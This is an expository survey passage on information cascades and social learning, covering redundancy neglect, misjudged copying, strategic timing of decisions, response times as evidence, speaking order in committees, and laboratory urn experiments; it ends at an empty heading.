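Suppose a critic's review gives odds of 5 to 1 that a restaurant is good. Two diners read it, and each combines it with a private signal, without knowing the other's opinion, and arrives at odds of 2 to 1. A fourth person knows all three opinions. Each diner's signal must have multiplied the odds by 2/5, so the combined odds are 5 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 4/5, and the restaurant is probably bad, although the critic and both diners think it is probably good. In log-odds, the fourth person adds the two diners' opinions and subtracts the critic's,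 because both diners have already counted it. If the critic had given higher odds and the diners had still arrived at 2 to 1, the fourth person should think the restaurant even less likely to be good.

The weights of 1, 1 and −1 add up to one. The published version of the paper, *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful*, gives one as the general limit, meaning that on balance a rational person follows at most one person in any connected group.

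Negative weights are necessary when two people have both learned from an earlier person but not from each other, and a later person sees all three. Eyster and Rabin proved that only this arrangement requires them, as long as observers can recover all the useful information behind what they see. This arrangement never occurs in a single line where everyone sees everyone before them, because one of any two people has always seen the other. If the last person can't see the critic's review, she has to estimate how much of the diners' agreement came from it.

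The same reasoning gives the rule for people who announce their beliefs two at a time, each seeing all the earlier rounds. Let S₃ be the sum of the two new signals in round 3, A₃ the sum of the two announcements, and T₃ the total of all signals so far, all in log-odds. Each of the two people announces her own signal plus the previous total, so their announcements contain that total twice:

A₃ = S₃ + 2T₂

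An observer wants it only once, as T₃ = S₃ + T₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives T₃ = A₃ − T₂. In the same way T₂ = A₂ − T₁, and T₁ is just A₁, so

T₃ = A₃ − A₂ + A₁

The observer alternately adds and subtracts each round's announcements, starting by adding the latest. With n people in each round, the rule becomes T₃ = A₃ − (n − 1)T₂. From the latest round backwards, the weights are 1, −2, 4 and −8 with three people per round, and 1, −3, 9 and −27 with four.

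Unanimous opinions can therefore be very weak evidence for the view they share, or even evidence against it. If two people say that H is 60 percent likely and the next two say the same, the evidence is exactly balanced. If people choose three at a time and all six in the first two rounds say 60 percent, the probability of H is only 23 percent. This is because the second three had seen three independent opinions that together made H 77 percent likely, and each had private evidence against H that lowered this to 60 percent.

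Delays have a similar effect. If each person can see every earlier announcement except the latest, as when a market reports trades late, the weights on the visible announcements, from newest to oldest, are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, repeating.

Few people seem likely to subtract old opinions in this way. Eyster and Rabin showed that if nobody does, much milder mistakes than complete naivety can produce false certainty. It is enough that, whenever several recent people all become more confident, each follower's confidence rises by some fixed proportion more than theirs did. People who move two at a time make this mistake if they add up the latest two announcements and ignore the older ones.

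In their main example, doctors can see what earlier doctors prescribed but not whether it worked. A good medicine cures 20 percent of patients and a bad one 10 percent. A doctor who cures a patient with a new medicine keeps using it until six further patients fail to recover. Later doctors copy her, but few see enough patients to reject the medicine. In one version, an average of 31 later doctors keep prescribing a bad medicine before one rejects it. A rational doctor who sees the first doctor and 31 followers using it should still give it up after six failures of her own, because only the first doctor's choice showed that anyone had recovered. If she counted each of the 32 doctors as a separate recovery, she would persist through 188 failures.

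When doctors see very few patients, a naive profession almost always keeps the first medicine that appears to work. If one medicine in ten is good, that first apparent success is a bad medicine 82 percent of the time. Eyster and Rabin had in mind the more than four centuries of treating syphilis with mercury, though they concede that it is still hard to prove that mercury did more harm than good.

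### Misjudging how many people copy

Most people probably know that some others are copying, but not how many. Bohren (2016), in *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification*, studied people choosing in turn between two options, where some see all the earlier choices and the rest see none. Those who see them realise that others may be copying too, but can be wrong about how many. Complete naivety is the extreme case in which everyone copies but believes that nobody else does.

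Suppose that in her model the signals are the same as before, 90 percent of people see the earlier choices, and the public belief in one option is close to certainty. Those who see the crowd then almost always follow it, so only people who cannot see it dissent. Their dissenting choices make up 7.5 percent of the total if the crowd is wrong and 2.5 percent if it is right, so each one has a weight of 1.10 against the crowd. The weight of an agreeing choice depends on how many people the observer thinks are copying.

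| Believed share of people who see earlier choices | Weight of one agreeing choice | Change in log-odds per 100 choices, crowd wrong | Change in log-odds per 100 choices, crowd right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.336 | +22.9 | +30.1 |
| 90% (correct) | 0.053 | −3.4 | +2.4 |
| 97% | 0.015 | −6.8 | −1.3 |

The last two columns show the change in the log-odds that the crowd's option is right. An observer who has the correct figure for the share of people copying becomes less confident in the crowd's option when it is wrong and more confident when it is right. If she thinks only half are copying, she becomes more confident in either case, so a wrong belief can become permanent. If she thinks 97 percent are copying, she discounts agreement so heavily that the few dissenters make her less confident even when the crowd is right. The public belief then never settles, and people keep returning to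 the wrong option.

Bohren proved that there is always a range around the true share such that the line learns the truth if people's estimate of the share falls within it. In this example, the range is 84 to 95 percent. If only half of all people see the earlier choices, it is 22 to 73 percent, so there is less room for error when copying is common.

The direction of the error matters for public information campaigns. The timing of a campaign does not affect what people believe in the long run if everyone reasons correctly, but it matters if they underestimate copying, because a false belief then grows stronger as more people act on it. Bohren's example is parents who see many others refusing a vaccine and treat each refusal as a separate judgement. She concludes that in such cases health agencies should publish the evidence early and often.

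People can count early signals too often without becoming falsely certain. Bohren describes a 2013 model by Guarino and Jehiel in which people know how often each choice occurs in each state, but not how choices depend on earlier ones. The first signal counts 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 times in the first five choices. Its weight keeps growing, but its share of the total shrinks to about 2 percent by the hundredth person, whereas in a naive line it stays at one-half. Later evidence therefore eventually outweighs the first signal in Guarino and Jehiel's model.

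### Adding up coin flips

In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) used a task that needs no knowledge of probability to test whether people neglect redundancy. Each of 168 students at University College London received a signal, which was the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 coin flips. She also saw the numbers that earlier students had entered, and had to enter the sum of those students' signals and her own. A perfect answer paid £24, and each unit of error cost 25 pence. The students learned the right answers only after they had made all their decisions.

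In half of the sessions, participants moved one at a time, so each only had to add her signal to the previous entry. In the other half, they moved four at a time, so each had to apply the weights 1, −3, 9 and so on to earlier entries.

| | One at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that fit the rational rule, from the third round on | 75% | 16% |
| Entries that fit complete naivety, from the third round on | 5% | 23% |
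| Average earnings | £18.25 | £14.93 |
| Average earnings if they had entered only their own signals | £16.99 | £18.32 |

Students who moved one at a time gained from seeing the earlier entries, though they would have done slightly better if they had inferred 31 percent less from them. Those who moved four at a time would have earned more if they had not seen the earlier entries. By the sixth round, their average entry was more than 600 away from zero, while the right answer was usually between 10 and 70.

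The students overcounted early signals, as predicted, but less than if they had been completely naive. Each first-round signal should count once in every later entry. It counted about 3 times in the third round and 20 times in the sixth, whereas completely naive students would have counted it 5 and 625 times. About 35 percent of third-round entries subtracted the first round correctly, but on average the students gave the first round almost no negative weight.

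The rational rule is also risky to follow when others don't. In one game, a student in the sixth round correctly applied the weights 1, −3, 9, −27 and 81 and entered −2,046, when the right answer was −2. The rule recovers the signals only if everyone before her has used it too. Otherwise, its large weights multiply other people's mistakes.

Eyster and colleagues relate their findings to an experiment by Enke and Zimmermann, whose subjects counted a source twice when several of their signals drew on it. Suppose one forecaster says 100, and three others each average that figure with a private estimate of 40 and report 70. The four original figures average 55, but someone who averages the four reports gets 77.5. To correct this, she would have to double each of the three later reports and subtract 100 from each result, which again puts negative weight on an older opinion.

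### A test that found too little trust

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence* (2018, published in a journal in 2021). Their subjects, also at University College London, took turns predicting whether a good was worth 0 or 100, stating a probability as a number from 0 to 100. Each had a signal that was right 70 percent of the time. Everyone after the first subject made two predictions, one after seeing the earlier predictions but before seeing their own signal, and another after seeing it. The first of these shows what subjects learned from others, separately from how they used their own information.

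The competing theories predict different weights for the earlier signals. For the fifth person, before she sees her own signal, they are as follows.

| Whose signal | Rational | Naive | Guarino and Jehiel | Overconfident | Median subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 8 | 4 | Below 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 3 | The same | 0.5 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 2 | The same | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 | The same | 0.5 |

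The overconfident people in the fifth column trust themselves to read a signal correctly but doubt that others can, and they all know this about one another, so they discount every earlier signal equally. The last column is based on equal weights, which the data did not contradict at any place in the line. Over all places, the estimated weight on someone else's signal was 0.49, with a margin of error from 0.33 to 0.71. The median subject thus treated someone else's 70 percent signal as if it were right about 60 percent of the time, while giving her own signal close to its full weight.

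Other subjects saw a series of signals directly instead of other people's predictions. They gave the first few signals full weight, so the discount in the main experiment came from doubts about other people, not from trouble with probabilities.

In both experiments, doubling weights were uncommon when people moved one at a time. The experiments differed in how much people trusted those before them. Three-quarters of the entries in the coin-flip experiment took the previous number at face value, while the median subject of Angrisani and colleagues went only halfway towards doing so. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the coin-flip task was easier, since people who find a sum simple can assume that others got it right. Their estimates describe the median subject, so they could miss a naive minority.

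Eyster and Rabin argued in 2010 that people could give others too little weight overall and still give the earliest signals too much weight compared with later ones. Angrisani and colleagues found that people gave similar weight to early and later signals, which counts against that claim when people choose one at a time. They did not test settings where several people choose at once, which is where the coin-flip experiment found the serious losses.

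In a long line, it matters a great deal which mistake is more common. If everyone gives each earlier signal half its proper weight, the evidence still accumulates and people later in the line still reach the truth, though with less confidence than they should have. A few naive people, who count repeated information as new, can do more harm. Eyster and colleagues simulated a line of 48 turns using the proportions from their one-at-a-time sessions: 81 percent of entries followed the rational rule, 11 percent were naive and 8 percent used only the person's own signal. The last person earned £8.26 on average, and would have earned £11.87 by ignoring everyone else.

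## What does an early decision reveal, and who should decide first?

Naive followers give the first choices in a line too much weight because they overlook copying. An observer who allows for copying must still consider who made those choices and why they went first. Most of the models so far assume that everyone has equally good information and a fixed place in line. If people differ in skill, the same person can help or harm the line depending on her position. Timing is also evidence if people choose when to act.

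### A slightly better first mover

In the product example, suppose one person's signal is right 72 percent of the time, everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time, and everybody knows this. If she goes first and adopts, the public log-odds are ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.944. An unfavourable signal subtracts only 0.847, so the second person adopts regardless of his signal, as does everyone after him. Everyone's choice therefore depends only on her signal and is right 72 percent of the time.

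If she goes second, she follows her own signal, because it is slightly stronger than the first person's. The third person can then infer both signals. If the signals agree, a cascade starts that is right 85.7 percent of the time. If they disagree, the third person follows his own signal, so his choice gives later people new information.

| First person's precision | Second person's precision | Everyone else's precision | Chance that the line ends in a correct cascade |
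|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 70% | 70% | 72.0% |
| 70% | 72% | 70% | 81.7% |
| 68% | 70% | 70% | 80.1% |

People far down the line are thus eight points better off when the first mover is right 68 percent of the time rather than 72 percent.

A person who arrives during a cascade should break with it if her signal points the other way and its accuracy is higher than the probability, given the earlier choices, that the crowd's option is right. After two people have adopted an option, that probability is 75.3 percent if people with tied evidence toss a coin, and 84.5 percent if they follow their own signals. An expert who is right 80 percent of the time should therefore break the cascade in the first case and join it in the second.

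If she would break a cascade when her own signal contradicts it, her agreement is informative too. Assuming people toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, her agreement raises the public belief from 75.3 to 92.4 percent. Her dissent lowers it to 43.3 percent, and the next person goes back to using his own signal. But observers who mistake her for an ordinary member of the line will give her agreement no weight.

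### Waiting for somebody else to act

Having the best-informed people decide later often helps, but they may not want to wait. They have the least to learn from others, so if waiting has drawbacks, they have the most reason to act early.

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied people who can invest now or wait to see what others do. Ohio State University lecture notes on the paper describe an economy in recession, where some firms notice projects that will succeed only if conditions have recovered. Noticing a project is a favourable sign, because more firms find one when conditions are good. Each firm could learn more by watching the others, but if they all wait, nobody learns anything.

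Suppose two firms face the same conditions, which are equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm finds a project with probability 0.7 in good conditions and 0.3 in bad ones. A project costs 0.6 and returns 1 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. A firm with a project is 70 percent sure that conditions are good, so it earns 0.1 on average by investing at once. It would be 84.5 percent sure if it knew the other firm had a project too, and 50 percent sure if it knew the other had none. Investing only when the other firm has a project would earn 0.142 on average, but waiting a period to find out reduces any profit by a tenth.

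If the other firm always invested at once, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.142, or 0.128, which is better than 0.1. If the other firm always waited, waiting would teach nothing and only cost time. In equilibrium, each firm with a project therefore invests at once with a probability λ that makes acting and waiting equally good:

0.1 = 0.9 × 0.142 × λ

This gives λ = 0.78. A firm that has waited invests if it sees the other invest. If it sees no investment, its confidence that conditions are good falls to 58 percent, too low to justify the cost, and it gives up. When both firms have projects, there is about a 5 percent chance that both wait and then give up, even though their combined information favours investing.

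Each firm earns 0.1 on average, the same as if it could not watch the other. In Chamley and Gale's general model, too, if some firms invest at the start, the cost of delay cancels out everything firms gain by learning from one another. All firms with projects invest immediately only if waiting is expensive enough. In the example, waiting one period would have to cost about 30 percent of the profit.

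The option to wait also changes what an observer should infer when a firm doesn't invest. In the example, an investment has a weight of 0.847, because only a firm with a project can invest. If the firm had to invest now or never, not investing would prove that it had no project and would have a weight of −0.847. If it can wait, not investing has a weight of only −0.526, because it may have a project and be waiting to see what others do.

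In a very large market, each firm invests with a tiny probability in any period, and the total rate of investment hardly depends on the number of firms. In a 1992 version of the paper, Gale and Chamley explain that extra firms only add to the number that delay. A quiet period ends in either a surge or a collapse. If firms are also very patient, they almost never invest in bad conditions, because they wait until they are nearly certain, but investment can still collapse in good conditions, so the likely mistake is too little investment. Herding can cause a collapse if firms can react almost immediately, but this risk disappears as the time between decisions gets longer.

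### When the strongest information comes out first

In that model, every firm with a project has the same information, so chance decides which acts first. Gul and Lundholm (1995), in *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, studied people with different information, which affects how long each is willing to wait.

For example, two analysts each know one number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and each has to forecast the sum of the two. An analyst loses more by waiting if her number is higher, so the one with the higher number speaks first. Suppose hers is 0.8. Because the other analyst hasn't spoken yet, she infers that his number is below 0.8, so she expects it to be 0.4 and forecasts 1.2. He can work out her number from her forecast and add his own.

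If the analysts had spoken in an assigned order, she would have had no reason to think his number was low and would have forecast 1.3. On average, the two forecasts differ by 0.25 in an assigned order and by 0.17 when the analysts choose when to speak. Gul and Lundholm point out that this clustering can look like a cascade, even though nobody has ignored any information. An observer who sees similar decisions close together therefore cannot conclude that the later ones were uninformative.

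In the model mentioned earlier, from Zhang's *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades* (1997), everyone waits for the person with the most precise signal to act and then copies her. Each person knows only how precise their own signal is. Suppose ten people's precisions are drawn at random, with every value between 50 and 90 percent equally likely. On average, a randomly chosen first mover would be right 70 percent of the time, and the most precise of the ten would be right 86 percent of the time. The first choice is therefore better evidence in this model than it would be if people chose in a random order.

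Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, corrected part of Zhang's result. In the revised equilibrium, people still delay strategically, but a cascade follows only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. Letting people choose when to act therefore leads to immediate copying in fewer cases than Zhang thought.

When people can choose when to decide, their timing affects how much weight an observer should give each choice. Suppose half of them are experts who are right 80 percent of the time and half are novices who are right 60 percent of the time, and the observer cannot tell them apart.

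| What the observer knows about the first chooser | Chance that the choice is right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| She had an assigned place | 70% | 0.847 |
| She moved early, and only experts do | 80% | 1.386 |
| She held back and then chose without seeing anyone else | 60% | 0.405 |

If nobody moves early, people can also infer that none of them is an expert. But these inferences depend on why people move early. If novices are more impatient, an early choice deserves less weight than one made at an assigned place in the order.

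People can sometimes wait but can't choose exactly when to act. *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?* (Bistritz, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2019) models this with turns in which one randomly drawn person can buy a product or wait for another turn. If people lose anything by waiting, a cascade becomes almost certain as the group grows, and only a small share of the group reveals its information first. But in a group of fixed size, as the loss from waiting approaches zero, a cascade of people buying a bad product can start only after half of the group has revealed its information. If people lose nothing by waiting, such cascades disappear.

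### Is the quickest person the best informed?

These models assume that people know how good their information is before they decide when to act. In the model by Stickler and colleagues, people instead gather evidence until they reach a fixed level of confidence, and those who decide first are less accurate if some of the evidence is shared. An early decision can reflect good information or a misleading run of shared evidence.

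*Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders* (2023) presents a computer model in which early decisions are usually a good guide for others. Its simulated individuals neglect the overlap between one another's opinions and so count some of them twice, much like the naive followers in the previous section. When they all update at the same time, they often fall into wrong cascades. When each decides in its own time, the best informed tend to go first, so double counting does less harm and the cascades they start are mostly correct.

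*Self-organized flexible leadership promotes collective intelligence in human groups* describes an experiment in which 219 students at Wageningen University, in 11 groups of 17 to 23, did a task that resembles spotting predators. They saw a picture of 72 fish for two seconds and had to choose "escape" if at least five were sharks and "stay" otherwise. In the first part, each student had five seconds to answer alone on a keypad, so that the researchers could measure individual decisions. The researchers concluded that leadership can improve a group's decisions when it arises within the group without anyone being appointed leader.

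Tump, Pleskac and Kurvers (2020), in *Wise or mad crowds?*, studied people who could see others' answers and choose when to give their own. They modelled each person as building up evidence over time, partly from others' visible choices. The quality of a cascade depended on how accuracy, confidence and response time were related. Later deciders benefit when confident people answer early and are usually right, but when a question misleads people into confident mistakes, the wrong answers come first.

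### Hesitation as evidence

Even a person with an assigned place can choose quickly or slowly. A standard model in psychology treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which rises or falls until it reaches an upper or lower boundary. If the average speed of the drift is μ, the boundaries lie at a distance b from the start, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

average time = (b/μ) × tanh(bμ/σ²),

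where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1. With σ = 1, the formula shows why a slow decision is ambiguous:

| Decider | Drift μ | Boundary b | Average time | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Weaker evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
| More caution | 1 | 2 | 1.93 | 98% |

A decision can take longer because the evidence is weaker, which makes it less reliable, or because the person deciding is more cautious, which makes it more reliable. Determining which effect is stronger requires data.

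In *Using Response Times to Infer Others’ Private Information*, Frydman and Krajbich (2022) ran a cascade experiment with 72 students at Ohio State University. In each round, eight of them predicted in random order which of two equally likely states was true. Each student had a private signal that was right two-thirds of the time, and a correct prediction earned $1. Everyone played 15 rounds in which they saw only the earlier choices and 15 in which they also saw how long each choice had taken. Every turn lasted ten seconds however quickly the student chose, so the others could not infer response times from the pace of the game.

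Students who chose with the majority took 1.9 seconds on average when their own signal agreed and 3.9 seconds when it disagreed. Someone who saw only the choice could not tell which case it was. Among students late in the line who followed the herd, only 66 percent had a signal that matched their choice.

If response times revealed signals perfectly, a choice in a cascade would no longer have zero weight. With a signal precision of two-thirds, a quick agreement would have a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. A slow agreement would have a weight of −0.69, making it evidence against the option chosen.

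The students did use the times this way. Frydman and Krajbich looked at people who chose fourth or later and whose signal conflicted with the previous choice.

| Previous choice | Followed own signal, times visible | Followed own signal, times hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 65.5% | 42.7% |
| Fast | 33.1% | 38.0% |

Seeing the times helped most when the first two students both had wrong signals. In those rounds, average earnings in this group of decisions rose from $0.11 to $0.30. Over all rounds, they rose only from $0.56 to $0.58, which could easily be chance. The first two signals should both be wrong in only one round in nine, and even complete knowledge of earlier signals would have raised expected earnings only from about $0.64 to $0.68.

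Slow choices in this experiment were less accurate overall. They came mainly when the signal conflicted with the crowd, and after adjusting for the difficulty of each choice, Frydman and Krajbich found no clear link between time and accuracy. Krajbich told Medical Xpress (*When to break from the herd*, 2021) that in other decisions a slow choice might be the more thoughtful one. A surgeon who takes a week over a difficult case may have used the time to reread the scans.

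The students also had no reason to disguise their hesitation, since nobody's earnings depended on what others did, and they took about as long when the times were visible as when they were hidden. In bargaining, however, hesitation can cost a buyer money. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, found that buyers reject an offer more slowly the more they would have gained from accepting it. A seller who notices the delay can hold out for a higher price, so buyers have an incentive to fake a quick refusal. Konovalov and Krajbich identified conditions in which buyers manipulate their times and others in which they don't. An observer should give response times less weight when the person deciding knows that someone will interpret them and could lose as a result.

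### Should juniors speak first?

Many institutions fix the order in which members speak. The Talmud has the lesser judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, give their opinions first in capital cases. US Supreme Court justices discuss cases in descending order of seniority. In the past they then voted in ascending order, reportedly to protect junior members from pressure.

*Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* provides some evidence of such pressure. In this cascade experiment, participants were given ranks. When a choice that contradicted their signal came from someone of higher rank rather than an equal, they conformed more and had less confidence in their own information.

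Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, asked which speaking order gets the most information out of a committee. The experts in their model want to look well informed once the truth comes out, and do not care what the committee decides. They know no more about their own ability than the public does. If public belief strongly favours one of two possible states, H, an expert whose signal points to the other, L, will think her signal is probably wrong and say H. With two possible signals, she reports hers honestly only if the public belief in H lies between 1 − p and p, where p is the probability that her signal is correct. A person choosing for herself would use her signal in the same range, so the results also apply to ordinary cascades.

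With two experts and two states that are equally likely at first, hearing the junior first reveals both signals. If the senior speaks first, the junior just agrees. This doesn't worsen a choice between two options, because the junior's signal could not have changed the decision.

With four experts, speaking in strict ascending order of accuracy can waste information. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, A is right 62.5 percent of the time, B 64.3 percent, C 73.5 percent and D 83.3 percent. If A and B both say H, the odds of H are 3 to 1. C's signal has a strength of only 2.8 to 1, so he says H even if it favours L. D's signal has a strength of 5 to 1, so if it favours L, she says L and the committee follows her. But C's signal may also have favoured H, and then the combined evidence from A, B and C outweighs hers by 8.3 to 5.

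| Order of speech | Committee is right |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (juniors first) | 83.3% |
| D, C, B, A (seniors first) | 83.3% |
| A, B, D, C | 85.3% |

In both strict orders, the committee always does what D recommends, so it might as well have asked her alone. When D speaks before C, her disagreement leaves the evidence balanced enough for C to say what he really thinks.

This suggests a modified rule in which the committee goes up from the least expert member, setting aside anyone who might merely repeat the others. If the rule sets aside only one person, who then speaks last, the committee uses all the information that matters. Some committees need a different order to achieve this, and for some groups of five no order does. Suppose five experts are each right about 70 percent of the time, with only tiny differences in accuracy. If the first two agree, the other three repeat them, even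 if their own signals all point the other way. The best order makes the committee right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent if it could see all five signals. Choosing each speaker based on what earlier ones said does not remove the problem.

Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that improving one member's information can lower the quality of a committee's decision, even if the committee then picks the best order for its new membership. In another five-person example, the two strongest experts together slightly outweigh the other three, and one order uses all the relevant information. After a small improvement among the weaker members, the three outweigh the two, but early agreement between the two strongest can keep the others from revealing information that should have prevailed.

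When the states are equally likely at first, the committee can avoid all this by asking everyone separately. This works less well when one state starts out more likely. Suppose H has a probability of 70 percent, the junior is right 65 percent of the time and the senior 75 percent. Asked separately, the junior says H whatever his signal is, and the committee is right 75 percent of the time. It does no better if he speaks first. If the senior speaks first and says L, the public belief in H falls to 44 percent, and the junior then follows his own signal. With the senior speaking first, the committee is right 78.5 percent of the time.

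The thesis *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, which studies two experts with the same career motives, also found that it generally works better when the senior expert speaks first. Letting the two choose when to speak worked better than either fixed order.

When speakers are only repeating the prevailing opinion, someone with a known bias against it can add new information. If opinion already favours H, an expert who cares only about reputation will not risk saying L, but one who also has an interest in L may report a signal for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest this as a reason to call on speakers from opposing sides, as the Speaker of the British House of Commons does. An extreme partisan would not help, because they would say L whatever the evidence.

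### Votes by people who care about the result

If members care only about whether the group decides correctly, the reputation problem goes away, and the order of votes need not matter, even though later voters know more. Dekel and Piccione (2000) showed in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* that if voters treat the two options symmetrically and their votes reflect their signals, an equilibrium of a simultaneous vote is also an equilibrium when they vote one at a time, in any order.

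A vote affects the result only if it is decisive. Take five members who decide by majority, each with a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The first two vote to adopt, and the third has an unfavourable signal. If she were choosing a product for herself, she would adopt. But her vote can change the committee's decision only if the last two members both vote to reject. In that case their signals cancel out the first two, so she should follow her own signal and vote to reject. The same reasoning leads every member to follow their own signal, and the committee is right 83.7 percent of the time.

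A voter in a simultaneous election already reasons as if the other votes were evenly split, so seeing some of them adds nothing she can use. A 1997 version of *On the Equivalence of Simultaneous and Sequential Binary Elections* distinguishes these voters, who ignore the earlier votes, from people in a cascade, who ignore their own signals. Under a unanimity rule, essentially all the equilibria are the same whatever the order of voting.

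But voters with a common goal can also follow one another. Ali and Kartik (2012) studied such equilibria in *Herding with Collective Preferences*. Suppose everyone in the committee of five expects the last three members to vote to adopt if the first two do. After two votes to adopt, the third member's vote cannot change the result, so she has no reason to vote against the others even if her signal is unfavourable. The same holds for the fourth and fifth. The committee is then right 81.9 percent of the time, the same as the debating experts in their best order.

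The same five votes to adopt can therefore deserve very different weights. If each member voted as though her vote would be decisive, the log-odds that adopting is right are 5 × 0.847, or 4.24, which is a probability of 98.6 percent. If the last three were following the first two, the log-odds are 1.69 and the probability is 84.5 percent. An observer cannot tell from a unanimous result which of these happened, but a single vote to reject after two votes to adopt would suggest that members were still using their own signals.

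## Do people and animals weigh earlier choices correctly in experiments?

An experimenter can check which participants used their own information, because she assigns the signals and knows how a perfect reasoner would use them.

### The urn experiment

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt turned the two-signal model into a game. Urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B holds one *a* and two *b*. A die roll decides which urn is in use. Six students then take turns in random order. Each draws a ball, looks at it in private, puts it back and announces to the others which urn she thinks is in use. A correct answer earns $2, and a session has 15 rounds.

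Each ball indicates the correct urn with probability two-thirds. If the first two students say A, the third should say A even if she drew a *b*. In 56 rounds of this version, earlier announcements favored one urn strongly enough to give a student reason to ignore her own ball, and cascades formed in 41 of those rounds. In theory, one cascade in five should form on the wrong urn if students with tied evidence follow their own balls. Some cascades in the laboratory did form on the wrong urn, after the first students drew misleading balls.

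These results don't show that the students used Bayes' rule. Someone who counts her own ball along with the announcements and goes with the majority would make the same choices, because all the balls are equally informative and a lead of two never shrinks once everyone is following it.

Anderson and Holt added four *a* balls to each urn to distinguish Bayes' rule from counting. The probability of drawing an *a* is then 6/7 from urn A and 5/7 from urn B, so an *a* multiplies the odds of A by only 1.2, while a *b* still halves them. Three *a* balls and one *b* give odds of 1.2³/2, or 0.86, so urn B is slightly more likely even though a count favours A by three to one. In this version, some choices fitted Bayes' rule and others fitted counting.

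### A better-informed line beside the first

Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) ran a sharper test in *Fragility of Information Cascades*, using the urn game with 96 students in Strasbourg. Urn A had a starting probability of 55 percent, which removes exact ties. In each session, nine students formed an ordinary line, with signals that were right two times out of three. Another seven, the experts, watched that line and made their own predictions, using signals that were right four times out of five.

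In theory, an expert whose signal opposes a cascade should always break it. A cascade on A rests on one ordinary signal and the slight lean towards A, so the odds are 2.4 to 1 in favour of A, while the expert's signal is worth 4 to 1 against it. An expert who counted every announcement at full value would instead join the herd by the third identical choice at the latest. The experts in the experiment behaved more like this. When their signals opposed a cascade, they broke it 65 percent of the time if the lead was two and half the time if it was three, but only about one time in six if it was four or more.

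The ordinary students also became more willing to join the majority as its lead grew. The second column of the table gives the share who joined the majority in a cascade even though their own balls opposed it. The other columns give the probability of A after a run of A choices, under three assumptions about how much information those choices contain. The fourth column is calculated from the rates in the second, assuming that students whose balls agreed with the majority always joined it.

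| A choices in a row | Joined despite a contrary ball | Belief in A if everyone reasons perfectly | Belief in A given what students did | Belief in A if everyone follows her own ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 64% | 71% | 79% | 83% |
| 3 | 76% | 71% | 81% | 91% |
| 4 | 84% | 71% | 82% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 71% | 84% | 99% |

In half of the sessions, Koessler and colleagues also paid the students for stating how likely each urn was. The students' stated beliefs kept rising with each further choice and stayed close to the last column, so they treated most earlier choices as if each simply reflected the ball that the chooser had seen. Their own choices matched their stated beliefs 97 percent of the time.

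The students were overconfident, but the standard theory is also wrong about this line. About a third of those whose balls contradicted a lead of two chose against it, so the next person's agreement did carry some information. After three A choices, the odds in the fourth column are 4.3 to 1, just enough to outweigh an expert's contrary signal. The experts who joined long herds therefore probably lost little or nothing, although they were much too sure of being right.

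*Behavioral Social Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2009) notes that across cascade experiments, a wrong cascade that breaks is often replaced by a correct one. The rates in the table also help explain this pattern. With a lead of two, a third of people draw a ball that contradicts the majority if the majority is right, and two-thirds do if it is wrong. If 36 percent of the people with contrary balls follow them, the next person breaks a correct cascade 12 percent of the time and a wrong one 24 percent of the time. Longer cascades break less often, so a wrong cascade that lasts tends to stay wrong.

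### How many steps ahead do people reason?

To discount copied choices, a person has to think about what her predecessors were thinking. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, studied this reasoning by charging a small price for signals. The first person should buy one. The second can infer it from her choice, and a signal of his own could at best produce a tie, so he should copy her without buying one. The third should realise that the second bought nothing, and do the same. In equilibrium, only the first person buys a signal, and everyone else copies her choice.

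Kübler and Weizsäcker's subjects bought far too many signals, though they bought fewer as a cascade went on. Kübler and Weizsäcker fitted a model with a separate error rate for each step of reasoning. The first rate describes how reliably a person picks the option she thinks is better, the second how reliably she thinks others do so, the third how reliably she thinks others think a further person does so, and so on. According to the estimates, the subjects' reasoning became noisier at each step, and their chains of reasoning were short.

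Koessler and colleagues fitted the same model to their ordinary line, measuring precision on a scale where zero means choosing at random. The students' own choices had a precision of 3.5. The students acted as if other people's choices had a precision of 2.5, and as if those people thought a further person's choices had a precision of 1.8. The precision at the fourth step could not be distinguished from zero. A student who stops there may understand that the person in front of her was copying, yet lose track of how much copying lies behind a run of seven. This fits the way stated beliefs kept rising.

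March and Ziegelmeyer proposed another explanation, in which people reason well about one another but differ in how much they trust their own signals. In their example, half the population weighs its own signal correctly, one-sixth ignores it, one-sixth counts it double and one-sixth counts it triple, and everybody knows these shares. If signals are correct 70% of the time, a person choosing third who counts her signal double or triple will still follow it after two adoptions. Each further adoption therefore adds a little evidence, and it takes 15 in a row before even those who count their signal triple will adopt against it. Cascades then start late and confidence rises with their length, as it does in the laboratory. It is hard to tell from choices alone whether people overweight their own signals or doubt that others chose carefully.

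### Do people follow others too rarely?

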